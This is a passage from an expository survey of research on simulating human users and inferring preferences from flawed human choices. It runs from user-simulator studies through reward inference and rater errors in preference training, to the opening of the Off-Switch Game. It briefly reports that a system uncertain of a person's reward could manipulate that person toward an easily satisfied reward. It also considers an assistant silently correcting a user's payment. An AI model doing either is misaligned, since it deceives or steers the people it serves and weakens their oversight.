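where *T* and *T*\* are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and α and β are settings. *D* is the total gap between the ratings after the program has lined them up, allowing one conversation to move more slowly than the other. If the real user's interest went 1, 2, 4 and the simulated user's went 1, 1, 2, 4, then *D* is zero, because interest rose in the same way with one extra turn. The simulator loses a little reward only for the extra length.

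After this training, the simulated users left their details in 50.5% of conversations, and people could no longer tell them from real users. TRACER also matched what the particular user did 79% of the time, compared with 51% to 58% for the general-purpose models. Most of the improvement came from rewarding the right outcome; removing the reward for matching the sequence lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

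The simulated rate is more accurate overall than for smaller groups. Among groups of similar users dealing with the same business, it was wrong by an average of 16.5 percentage points, though chance could explain some of that error because each group had only about five conversations. TRACER seems more reliable for comparing assistants. When Chen and colleagues had people play the customer with seven assistants, the assistants' ranking by success rate was nearly the same as with TRACER. However, those people were acting and had no contact details at stake.

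### Looking for the assistant inside the simulator

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the source of the problem in a model's internal activity. They had a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Subtracting one pattern of activity from the other and averaging over conversations gives the *user role vector*:

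$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(h_{\text{user}}(d) - h_{\text{assistant}}(d)\right)$$

Here *h* is the activity at one layer of the network during the reflection on conversation *d*. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction should remove the topic and leave what distinguishes the two roles. The vector mostly pointed away from traits such as cooperativeness and accommodation, but only modestly.

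Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity made its messages shorter, more casual and less dense with information. Their resemblance to real users' messages rose from 1.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale at the best layer.

Behaviour was harder to correct. The vector made the simulated user more likely to leave but did not make the timing much more accurate. The researchers showed the model real conversations that had ended at the eighth turn and asked after each turn whether the user would give up. The model predicted that the user would leave early in 48% of conversations without the vector and in 67% at the strongest setting. It identified the right moment at most 6% of the time, and at the strongest setting it often predicted that the user would leave after the first message.

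The vector also made different simulated users more alike. When Jeong and colleagues gave the model a profile of a particular user, stronger settings of the vector hid the traits in the profile. A developer who used the vector to make simulated users less like assistants could therefore lose the real differences between users.

### Simulated volunteers and rational choice

Researchers who study decisions need simulated participants to choose as people do, not just sound like them, because the choices are their data. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in each of 9,831 problems. They compared the predictions with the simple rule of choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, or average winnings.

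People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 but with people's choices at only 0.61. Asking the models to make the choices themselves, as if they were participants, gave similar results. Without the reasoning step, the predictions were noisy and sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities. GPT-4o came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

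The simulated participants also barely varied. In a sample of 1,000 problems, the models that reasoned before answering gave the same answer each time they were given the same problem, even at a temperature that normally produces some variety. If 60% of people choose one gamble, a hundred participants simulated this way will all choose it or all reject it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from books and articles whose writers and editors had removed many of the mistakes. In a separate task, they also had GPT-4o infer what someone liked from what they chose. Its answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to treat other people as rational. A simulated participant may therefore seem quite human to a researcher reading its answers, because it behaves as people expect others to.

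More recent work shows that less rational models can also be poor simulations of people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. The leading models trained to reason at length chose almost exactly like a program that maximizes average winnings, with correlations of 0.86 or more. The conversational models were much less rational, but they weren't much like people either. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42. The order of the options and whether the same gamble was described in terms of gains or losses influenced the conversational models far more than they influenced people.

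Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out human departures from the rule, so the exact correlations may not apply elsewhere. But they also compared related versions of open models, and training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the difference between them. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Sparks of Rationality* that letting a model think before it answers moves its choices towards the highest expected value. A researcher who switches to a model that reasons better may therefore get a less accurate simulation of human participants.

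Models differ widely in how they choose between a gamble and a sure amount. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure amount and 3% of those that were worth less. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 32% and 23%, so the value of the gamble had little effect on its choices.

How closely a model's answers resemble people's also depends on the type of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on classic psychology questions. On questions about preferences, such as whether to take a sure gain or gamble, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus matched the majority of people on four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 on one. On questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, larger and newer models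 were more often right. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro two. A single simulated participant could therefore be human-like about risk but unusually good at statistics. These well-known questions may also appear in the models' training text along with the usual human answers, a problem Ge and colleagues tried to avoid by writing new questions.

Telling a model to have a human feeling can exaggerate that feeling's effect on its behavior. When Tak and colleagues instructed Qwen3 to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds. Frightened people become more cautious, but they still respond to the odds. Changing the model's internal activity instead produced a more gradual and human-like effect, but did so less reliably.

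### Human answers that do not hold up

A model can also match people on one question and then diverge when the question changes slightly. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected value is infinite. Yet people offer only a small sum to play.

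Most of the 28 models also made small offers, with a median of $10 at the usual temperature. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected value $21. 26 of the models now offered the expected value, although people might be expected to offer less than before because the enormous prizes were gone. These models had answered as people do when the expected value was infinite, but switched to the calculated value once it was finite. Telling the models to answer like a human lowered many of the offers but didn't change most of these patterns.

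Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a similar mismatch in shopping. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product, and described the purchase either as something like a treat or as a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium version more often in the first case, as people do. The theory is that people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. The researchers could test this in ten of the models by varying prices and descriptions, and they found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and description.

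A shop that used these models to test an advertisement might correctly predict that calling jam a treat would sell more of the expensive jam. But it could easily get the wrong answer if it then used them to find out how far it could raise the price.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which participants saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that held a coin. People bet little when the colours were split six to four and much more when they were split nine to one. Two of the five models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% of what they had at every split. They scored higher than people, but an experimenter using these models in place of people would have concluded that the odds don't affect how much people bet.

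Simulated groups can also be misleading. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationality Check!* that groups of models were more cooperative and more uniform than groups of people. Fitting a model to human choices, as with Centaur, removes some of these problems, but the fitted model has to pass the same tests.

### Simulated students

A trainee teacher or an automated tutor could practise on simulated students without trying real students' patience with bad explanations. The practice is useful only if the simulated students make the same kinds of mistakes as real ones.

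Jeong and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of real maths-tutoring conversations. They told Qwen 3.5 to act as a confused student, and another language model labelled what the real and simulated students did. The table shows the percentage of students' messages that contained each behaviour. The last column shows the results with the user role vector added at its strongest setting.

| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated students | Simulated, with vector |
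|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Making a mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| Asking for clarification | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

The simulated students made slightly more mistakes than real ones, but they showed about a sixth as many misunderstandings and asked for clarification twice as often. A tutor trained on them would get little practice at noticing when a student has misunderstood but doesn't say so.

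The vector brought misunderstandings close to the real rate, but it also produced far too many mistakes and too much doubt. The model resembled the real student more when the researchers gave it a profile of that student's writing, way of working and knowledge, and had it reason first. This raised its overall resemblance from 2.6 to 3.4 out of 5, while the vector alone raised it only to 2.7.

These results come mainly from one fairly small model, and a language model also produced the labels. The results are also only counts of errors, with no explanation of them. Suppose a student says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the numerators and the denominators. The same student will probably say that 1/4 + 1/5 = 2/9. A tutor can point out that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so it can't be the sum of 1/2 and 1/3. If the student understands this, both errors should disappear.

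A simulated student that has only been told to make mistakes might answer two fifths the first time and three sevenths the next. It has no underlying belief for an explanation to correct. It may also switch to the right answer as soon as the tutor says anything encouraging. Like the chess network in *Playing Dumb*, it may contain the correct answer all along.

To test a simulated student, a builder can change the numbers in a problem and check whether the wrong answers still follow the same rule. The builder can then give real and simulated students the same lesson and compare which errors go away. Matching the overall error rate is much easier than passing either test.

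### When a cleaner simulator is good enough

A tidy, cooperative simulator is enough to test whether the shoe shop's chatbot works at all. If the chatbot can't process a refund when a simulated customer gives the order number, the date and the reason in one clear message, it is unlikely to do better with a real customer. The simulator can check for such faults cheaply and repeatedly. But passing the test is weak evidence of how many real customers would get their refunds.

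Suh and colleagues found no significant benefit from the realistic simulator in maths and coding, so a clean one may also be enough for training an assistant on problems with a definite answer. But a clean simulator is a poor choice for measuring success on those problems, because Naous and colleagues found that the score depended heavily on how the user behaved.

Typos are worth adding to a simulated user's messages when testing how a chatbot handles them, for example whether it recognizes a misspelt street name. In other tests they may change very little. A customer who misspells every word but supplies all the facts when asked is easier to help than one who forgets the order number.

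A simulated customer who writes "hurry up" and then patiently answers six more questions is impatient only in style. Real impatience loses the shop customers, so a simulator has to reproduce roughly when customers leave and what provokes them to. If the developers make the chatbot ask fewer questions, the share of simulated customers who stay should rise by about as much as it would among real customers. The developers can check this by comparing the two versions of the chatbot in a small trial with real customers.

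## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

Reward inference needs a faithful account of human error even when the builder wants an assistant to serve people's ideal choices. The assistant rarely observes an ideal choice. It has to infer what people would have done at their best from what they did, which requires an account of how they tend to go wrong.

Machine-learning researchers usually study the problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*. They try to infer from a person's behaviour the reward that person was pursuing, where the reward is a number for how good each action or outcome is to them.

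### Cake or fruit

Suppose that over 100 evenings someone eats cake for dessert on 70 and fruit on 30. Under Boltzmann choice with a rationality parameter of 1, the two frequencies give the gap in value:

$$v_{\text{cake}} - v_{\text{fruit}} = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85$$

An assistant that used this formula would conclude that the person prefers cake.

Now suppose that the sight of cake is tempting. It adds 1.5 to cake's pull at the moment of choice but doesn't make the person any happier to have eaten it. The same frequencies then give

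$$v_{\text{cake}} - v_{\text{fruit}} + 1.5 \approx 0.85, \qquad v_{\text{cake}} - v_{\text{fruit}} \approx -0.65$$

so the person prefers fruit. Both accounts predict cake on 70% of evenings. Watching for another thousand evenings would measure the 0.85 more precisely, but it would not reveal how much of it is temptation.

The assistant might learn more by asking the person to order desserts a week ahead, when no cake is in sight. If temptation disappears at that distance, the second account predicts cake in only 34% of the orders, while the first still predicts 70%. Even if the result were 34%, somebody could argue that people order the dessert they think they ought to want, and that the evening choice shows what they really want. The orders would show that the two choices differ, but we would need a further assumption to say which one is the mistake.

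### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and lapses. The person's policy is

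$$\pi = p(R)$$

and an observer who knows π has to work out both *p* and *R*.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further watching would reveal nothing new. Even then, any reward *R* fits the person's behavior, because we can define a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. For example, the cake eater might want celery but have a planner that produces cake 70% of the time whatever the reward.

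Nobody would believe this about the cake eater, and the usual way to exclude such explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that the simplest explanations include three absurd ones:

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
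- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Each action they take has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the highest.
- The person is perfectly irrational and hates everything they do. Each action they take has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the lowest.

The absurd explanations are simple because each one only adds a few lines to the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, since every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour too.

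A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much the person will pay for something. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate, wine and everything else. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and one person may change their mind about it. A sensible explanation therefore probably needs a longer program than the absurd ones, although this is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann argue for informally.

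Reversing an explanation of a person's choices provably makes it almost no more complex. If the explanation consists of a sensible planner and a reward, we can flip the sign of every reward and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few characters. We therefore can't tell what a person wants from the exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation.

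These results depend on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the right explanation in a single character, but its designer would already have to know that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone doesn't solve it either, because one of the two is already trivial in each absurd explanation.

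People nevertheless infer each other's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that an AI system needs some too, because it cannot learn them from observation alone. One such assumption would be that a choice made under temptation is weaker evidence of what someone wants.

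Knowing how someone reached a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If we could see that her decision depended on her cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards, which also requires assumptions.

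The choice of planner matters even more when a system can influence the person. A shop's program that treats every purchase as rational will count sales after a manipulative advertisement as evidence that customers wanted the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a system's estimate of someone's reward is uncertain, it can raise its own estimate of how well it is doing by changing the person's behaviour to fit a reward that is easy to satisfy.

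### Modelling temptation and false beliefs

One response is to write down specific human errors and infer them together with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward delayed by *d* days loses value according to

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather take $100 now. A month ahead, $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, but changes their mind and takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

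In the paper's examples, a person walks around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. The shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A *naive* planner doesn't expect to be tempted, sets off for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. A *sophisticated* planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, and in whether their planning is naive or sophisticated. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the observed person is like that.

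In one test, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the vegetarian café once, taking the longer route to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as random error. The detour is the key evidence, because someone who simply liked doughnuts would have no reason to avoid the shop.

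The researchers then asked 50 people, and 54% said the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Other experiments gave clearer support. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously gone to the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the route.

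Participants without such background more often explained the routes by the walker's tastes or false beliefs. For example, they suggested that the walker didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop, or had gone to a noodle shop without realizing it was closed. In both versions of this experiment, the program's three best explanations matched the participants'.

This agreement shows that the program's assumptions match the ones people make about each other, but not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues say the field needs other standards to test against. Their program also accounts only for the errors they built into it.

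### Learning the bias from data

An AI system that assumes the wrong bias can misjudge what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

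Shah and colleagues tried to use data to learn how a person plans, without specifying the person's biases in advance. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

Each of these rules out some of the absurd explanations. If we know that someone wanted fruit in one task and cake in another, and they got what they wanted both times, their planner must depend on the reward. If people are nearly optimal, they can't be pursuing the opposite of what they want. But someone has to supply the known rewards, and near-optimality is little help in interpreting the choice of cake, because a moderately tempted person isn't behaving absurdly under either account.

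The researchers tested their methods on simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares contained rewards or penalties. The simulations used six kinds of planner, with and without Boltzmann noise: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident (expecting moves to work more reliably than they do) and underconfident.

A neural network served as the planner. In the method with known rewards, it learned from 7,000 tasks and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the method without known rewards, it first learned to plan optimally and then adjusted its planning and its reward estimates together. The table shows how much of the possible reward a system would earn by acting on the rewards each method inferred.

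| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Network learns, known rewards | Network learns, near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Optimal with noise | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
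| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. The joint method needed the near-optimal start, though, and earned only 3% without it, as we would expect from the theorem.

The last column replaces the network with an exact calculation. For people who made no random errors, the exact planner did better than either learning method, even when it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. That fits the results for people who made no random errors, but the exact planner failed badly with several of those who did, and its average was well below that of the learning methods. The results also depend on the networks available in 2019. A better network might remove much of the harm from inaccuracy, but it would still need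 the assumptions.

### When mistakes reveal more than perfect choices

A perfectly rational person who prefers cake would choose it every evening, whether the preference was slight or strong. A person who follows Boltzmann choice would lapse less often the stronger the preference, so an observer can infer its strength from how often they lapse.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that this advantage extends well beyond random error. They simulated people with several types of bias in small artificial worlds with 64 possible rewards. The system was given the exact type and strength of each person's bias. With enough observations, every type of bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did.

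A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver has to merge into another lane, and the system has to work out which of four possible rewards the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four rewards. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if the reward gives speed little weight, but starts to overtake by going off the road if it gives speed a lot of weight.

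Judging by its average log scores, the system typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% when the driver planned five and 25% when the driver planned seven. Guessing among the four possible rewards would also give 25%, so the system learned almost nothing from the best driver, who planned seven steps ahead.

The benefit disappears when the system misunderstands the bias. Chan and colleagues also had the system assume Boltzmann choice when the simulated people had other biases. Its conclusions could then be worse than its guess before seeing any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they don't notice a larger one further away. A system that assumes Boltzmann choice will infer that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

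However, the system's model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, it was enough to model the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. A system that modeled the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. These results are encouraging for builders who know roughly how people err in a task, but the people in these tests were all simulated, each with a single bias. Real people have several biases, and nobody can look up their true rewards to check what the system inferred.

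### Mistakes that repeat

Boltzmann choice treats every decision as a separate draw. Someone who misses the best option today is no more likely to miss it tomorrow, so the formula can't represent a habit. Cassidy Laidlaw, who later led the work on AssistanceZero, and Anca Dragan dealt with this in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022). They apply the formula to whole policies instead of single actions:

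$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here *J*(π) is the total reward that a policy earns on average. The model assumes that each person keeps to one policy. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person may have a fairly good policy with a consistent flaw. As the system watches someone, it shifts its predictions towards the policies that fit what they have done.

Suppose a commuter can take a short route or a long one, and the short one is better by 1. Ordinary Boltzmann choice with β = 1 gives the short route a 73% chance, even after the commuter has taken the long one ten days in a row. In a simple version of the policy distribution, each policy is a fixed chance *q* of taking the short route and has a weight of *e*<sup>3.2*q*</sup>. This version also gives 73% at the start, but after ten days on the long route it gives the short route only about an 11% chance.

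The difference also matters when the system infers what people want. Suppose it starts by treating the commuter as equally likely to prefer either route. After ten trips by the long route, the odds that the commuter prefers it are about 22,000 to 1 under ordinary Boltzmann choice. Under the policy distribution, they are only about 14 to 1, because a single bad habit could explain all ten trips. The distribution doesn't show whether the commuter has such a habit, but it keeps the system from counting one mistake as ten separate pieces of evidence.

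Real policies are much more complicated, so Laidlaw and Dragan used neural networks to approximate the distribution. In Overcooked, the resulting model predicted people's behaviour about as well as models trained by imitation, while using far less human data. They tested how well it could predict and work with people when the reward was known, but not whether it could help infer an unknown reward.

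### How wrong can the human model be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so a builder needs to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can. Their result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observations and any assumed model, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every situation and for every possible reward. Yet the system's estimate of that person's reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

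The example works by making the person's behaviour differ from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data. Suppose the system has seen a driver turn the wheel by 12.3456 degrees, and drivers who dislike speed are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an angle within an extremely narrow band around that value. The band is so narrow that the model's overall probabilities are still almost correct. But the observed turn is overwhelming evidence that the driver dislikes speed, and the system misses it.

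Real people are unlikely to behave like this. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases, and found one called strong log-concavity. Suppose a single number θ describes the reward, such as how much a driver values speed. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must form a single hill that curves downward at least at some minimum rate *c*. An action can't become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. If this holds for both the person and the model, then on average

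$$(\text{error in } \theta)^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the human model}$$

where the error in the human model is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. With *c* = 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.14. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation example that breaks the condition, so a builder can't take it for granted.

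A builder could easily misread this guarantee, because a human model can predict choices well without being accurate in the sense that the theorem requires. In the cake example, a model without temptation can fit the data perfectly by setting the gap at 0.85 and predicting cake on 70% of evenings. But the theorem measures the model's error at the person's true reward. If the true gap is −0.65, the model predicts cake on only 34% of evenings, and the divergence is about 0.27. The builder can't calculate that divergence without already knowing the reward. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model were right, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

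They tested the relationship in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated players underestimated risk, cared too little about the future, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game. In each case, when the errors in the human model were small, the errors in the inferred reward were small too.

The researchers also collected games from ten people, who tended to account poorly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. When the system modelled these players as nearly optimal, it misjudged where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, and the system's estimates improved as they moved its human model towards that policy in steps.

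This is evidence that human errors can cause less trouble than the worst case. But the hidden reward was a single number, and the researchers improved their model of the human by mixing in more of the correct answer. Someone who has to refine such a model by guesswork may not make such steady progress.

### Raters' mistakes in preference training

Developers of language models face the same problem on a large scale when they train on raters' choices between pairs of answers. They train a *reward model* to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for predicting a choice from the scores, the *Bradley–Terry model*, is Boltzmann choice between the two answers, with their scores as the values and a rationality parameter of 1.

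The formula makes strong assumptions about raters' mistakes. The chance of choosing the worse answer depends only on the difference in score, so raters are equally careful with every pair. They don't favour the answer they read first, or the longer one, unless it is better. The better answer always wins more than half the votes, and an even split means the two answers are equally good.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, objects that a comparison can be difficult for two reasons. The answers may really be close in quality. Or one may be much better, but in a way that a busy rater is unlikely to notice, such as the absence of a subtle factual error. To separate these cases, Xing writes the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over the other as

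$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would see after careful thought, β is the attention the rater gives this pair, and η is a bias unrelated to quality. If a serious hidden error makes Δ = 3 but β is only 0.1, the better answer wins 57% of the votes. With β = 1, it would win 95%. A pair with full attention and a true difference of 0.3 also produces a 57% majority, so we can't tell a serious error from a trivial one from the votes alone.

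Uneven attention can make a reward model rank options in the wrong order even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because C's faults stand out beside B. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B first because it treats B's large margin over C as a difference in quality, though part of that margin comes from extra attention. More votes in the same proportions would make the estimates more precise but leave the order wrong.

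Xing proves that if attention and leanings can differ from pair to pair, any set of qualities can fit any set of votes, so a more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem. This result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and the leaning η plays the same role as temptation in the cake example. With β = 1, a true difference of −0.65 and a leaning of 1.5 add up to 0.85.

Raters' attention also affects how many votes a developer needs. The number needed to tell which of two answers is better grows roughly as 1/β², so if raters are a tenth as attentive, the developer needs about a hundred times as many votes. The developer may therefore learn more from the same budget by paying for fewer comparisons and giving raters time to check the facts.

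Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the log odds of one model beating the next would sum to zero around any loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, no set of scores could account for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone (*p* = 0.008).

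The misfit is therefore real but small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Uneven attention may not be the cause, because different people asked different questions, and combining their votes can produce the same pattern. The result is stronger evidence against using a single score than for Xing's explanation of why a single score fails.

Response times might supply some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in closeness affected some participants' choices up to six times as strongly as others', whereas a standard reward model treats all raters alike. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size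 of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none.

These judgments were about angles rather than the quality of an answer. A rater who never notices a factual error might respond just as they would to two equally good answers, so developers would need to test response times on pairs of answers with known hidden flaws.

### People who are still learning

Most reward inference assumes that the way a person chooses stays the same. But someone who has just joined a film site may not yet know which films they like, so their early choices are partly experiments. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what a system can infer from such a person's choices when it can't see how much they enjoyed them.

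The only assumption at first is that the person's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero as they learn. A very simple method can then identify what the person likes best by predicting that their latest choice is their favourite. When the person faces the same decision repeatedly, the method's total loss is at most slightly greater than the person's.

No method can be sure of recovering how much a person values the options they don't choose. Someone who always watches thrillers may dislike all other films or may like every genre equally. Their choices are the same in both cases, so observing more of them won't reveal which is true.

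The system can learn more if the person keeps making Boltzmann errors while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. It can then count how often they choose each option and convert the frequencies into values, as with the 60/30/10 chess position. The early experiments remain in the count but make up a shrinking share of it. If the person learns at a typical rate, the system's average error also falls towards zero. As in the work by Chan and colleagues, continuing mistakes provide information that perfect choices would not. However, the system must know the rationality parameter, and the errors must follow the Boltzmann formula.

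The paper contains only proofs and isn't specifically about people who rate language models, but these raters may also learn as they work, especially on unfamiliar subjects. In the kidney studies, some participants came to rely on fewer facts over several sessions. If each rater judges only a few dozen pairs, early misunderstandings could make up a large part of the data, and a standard reward model gives them the same weight as later judgments. A developer could check for this by showing raters some of their first comparisons again at the end. If their answers change in a consistent direction, the raters were probably still learning when they gave the first ones, or have changed their minds since.

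## Deciding whether to correct, follow or copy a person's error

A good human model can warn an assistant that someone has probably made a mistake, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do next. Suppose an assistant manages the spending of a woman called Nora. It pays her bills, watches her accounts and can buy things for her. Three things happen in one month:

- Nora types an instruction to pay a plumber $4,500. The invoice is for $450.
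- She orders a takeaway late at night, as she does most nights. At the end of every month she looks at the total and wishes she had cooked more often.
- She renews the storage of a piano for $90 a month. Nobody plays it, and it would sell for about $200. It was her mother's, and when friends question the expense she says she would rather pay than lose it.

The plumber's payment is a slip, and the takeaways may be a systematic error. Her decision to keep the piano reflects a real difference in values, and it looks like a mistake only to someone who ignores her reason.

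The assistant could correct the payment without telling Nora and send $450. It could hold the payment and point out the mismatch, or ask her what the extra money is for. It could comply and send $4,500. It could also do what Nora would have done, without waiting for her. In the takeaway example, it would order noodles at ten o'clock because she was about to order them herself. It would have predicted her behavior accurately, but she would still regret the bill at the end of the month.

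An assistant that uses an invoice to correct Nora's payment should tell her about the change, which takes a few seconds. She may be paying in advance for a new bathroom, and if the assistant says nothing, she may not discover its mistake until the plumber doesn't turn up.

### The value of asking first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act at once, which produces *U*, switch itself off, which produces zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting produces *U* when the action is good and zero when it is bad, so it is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either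 way.

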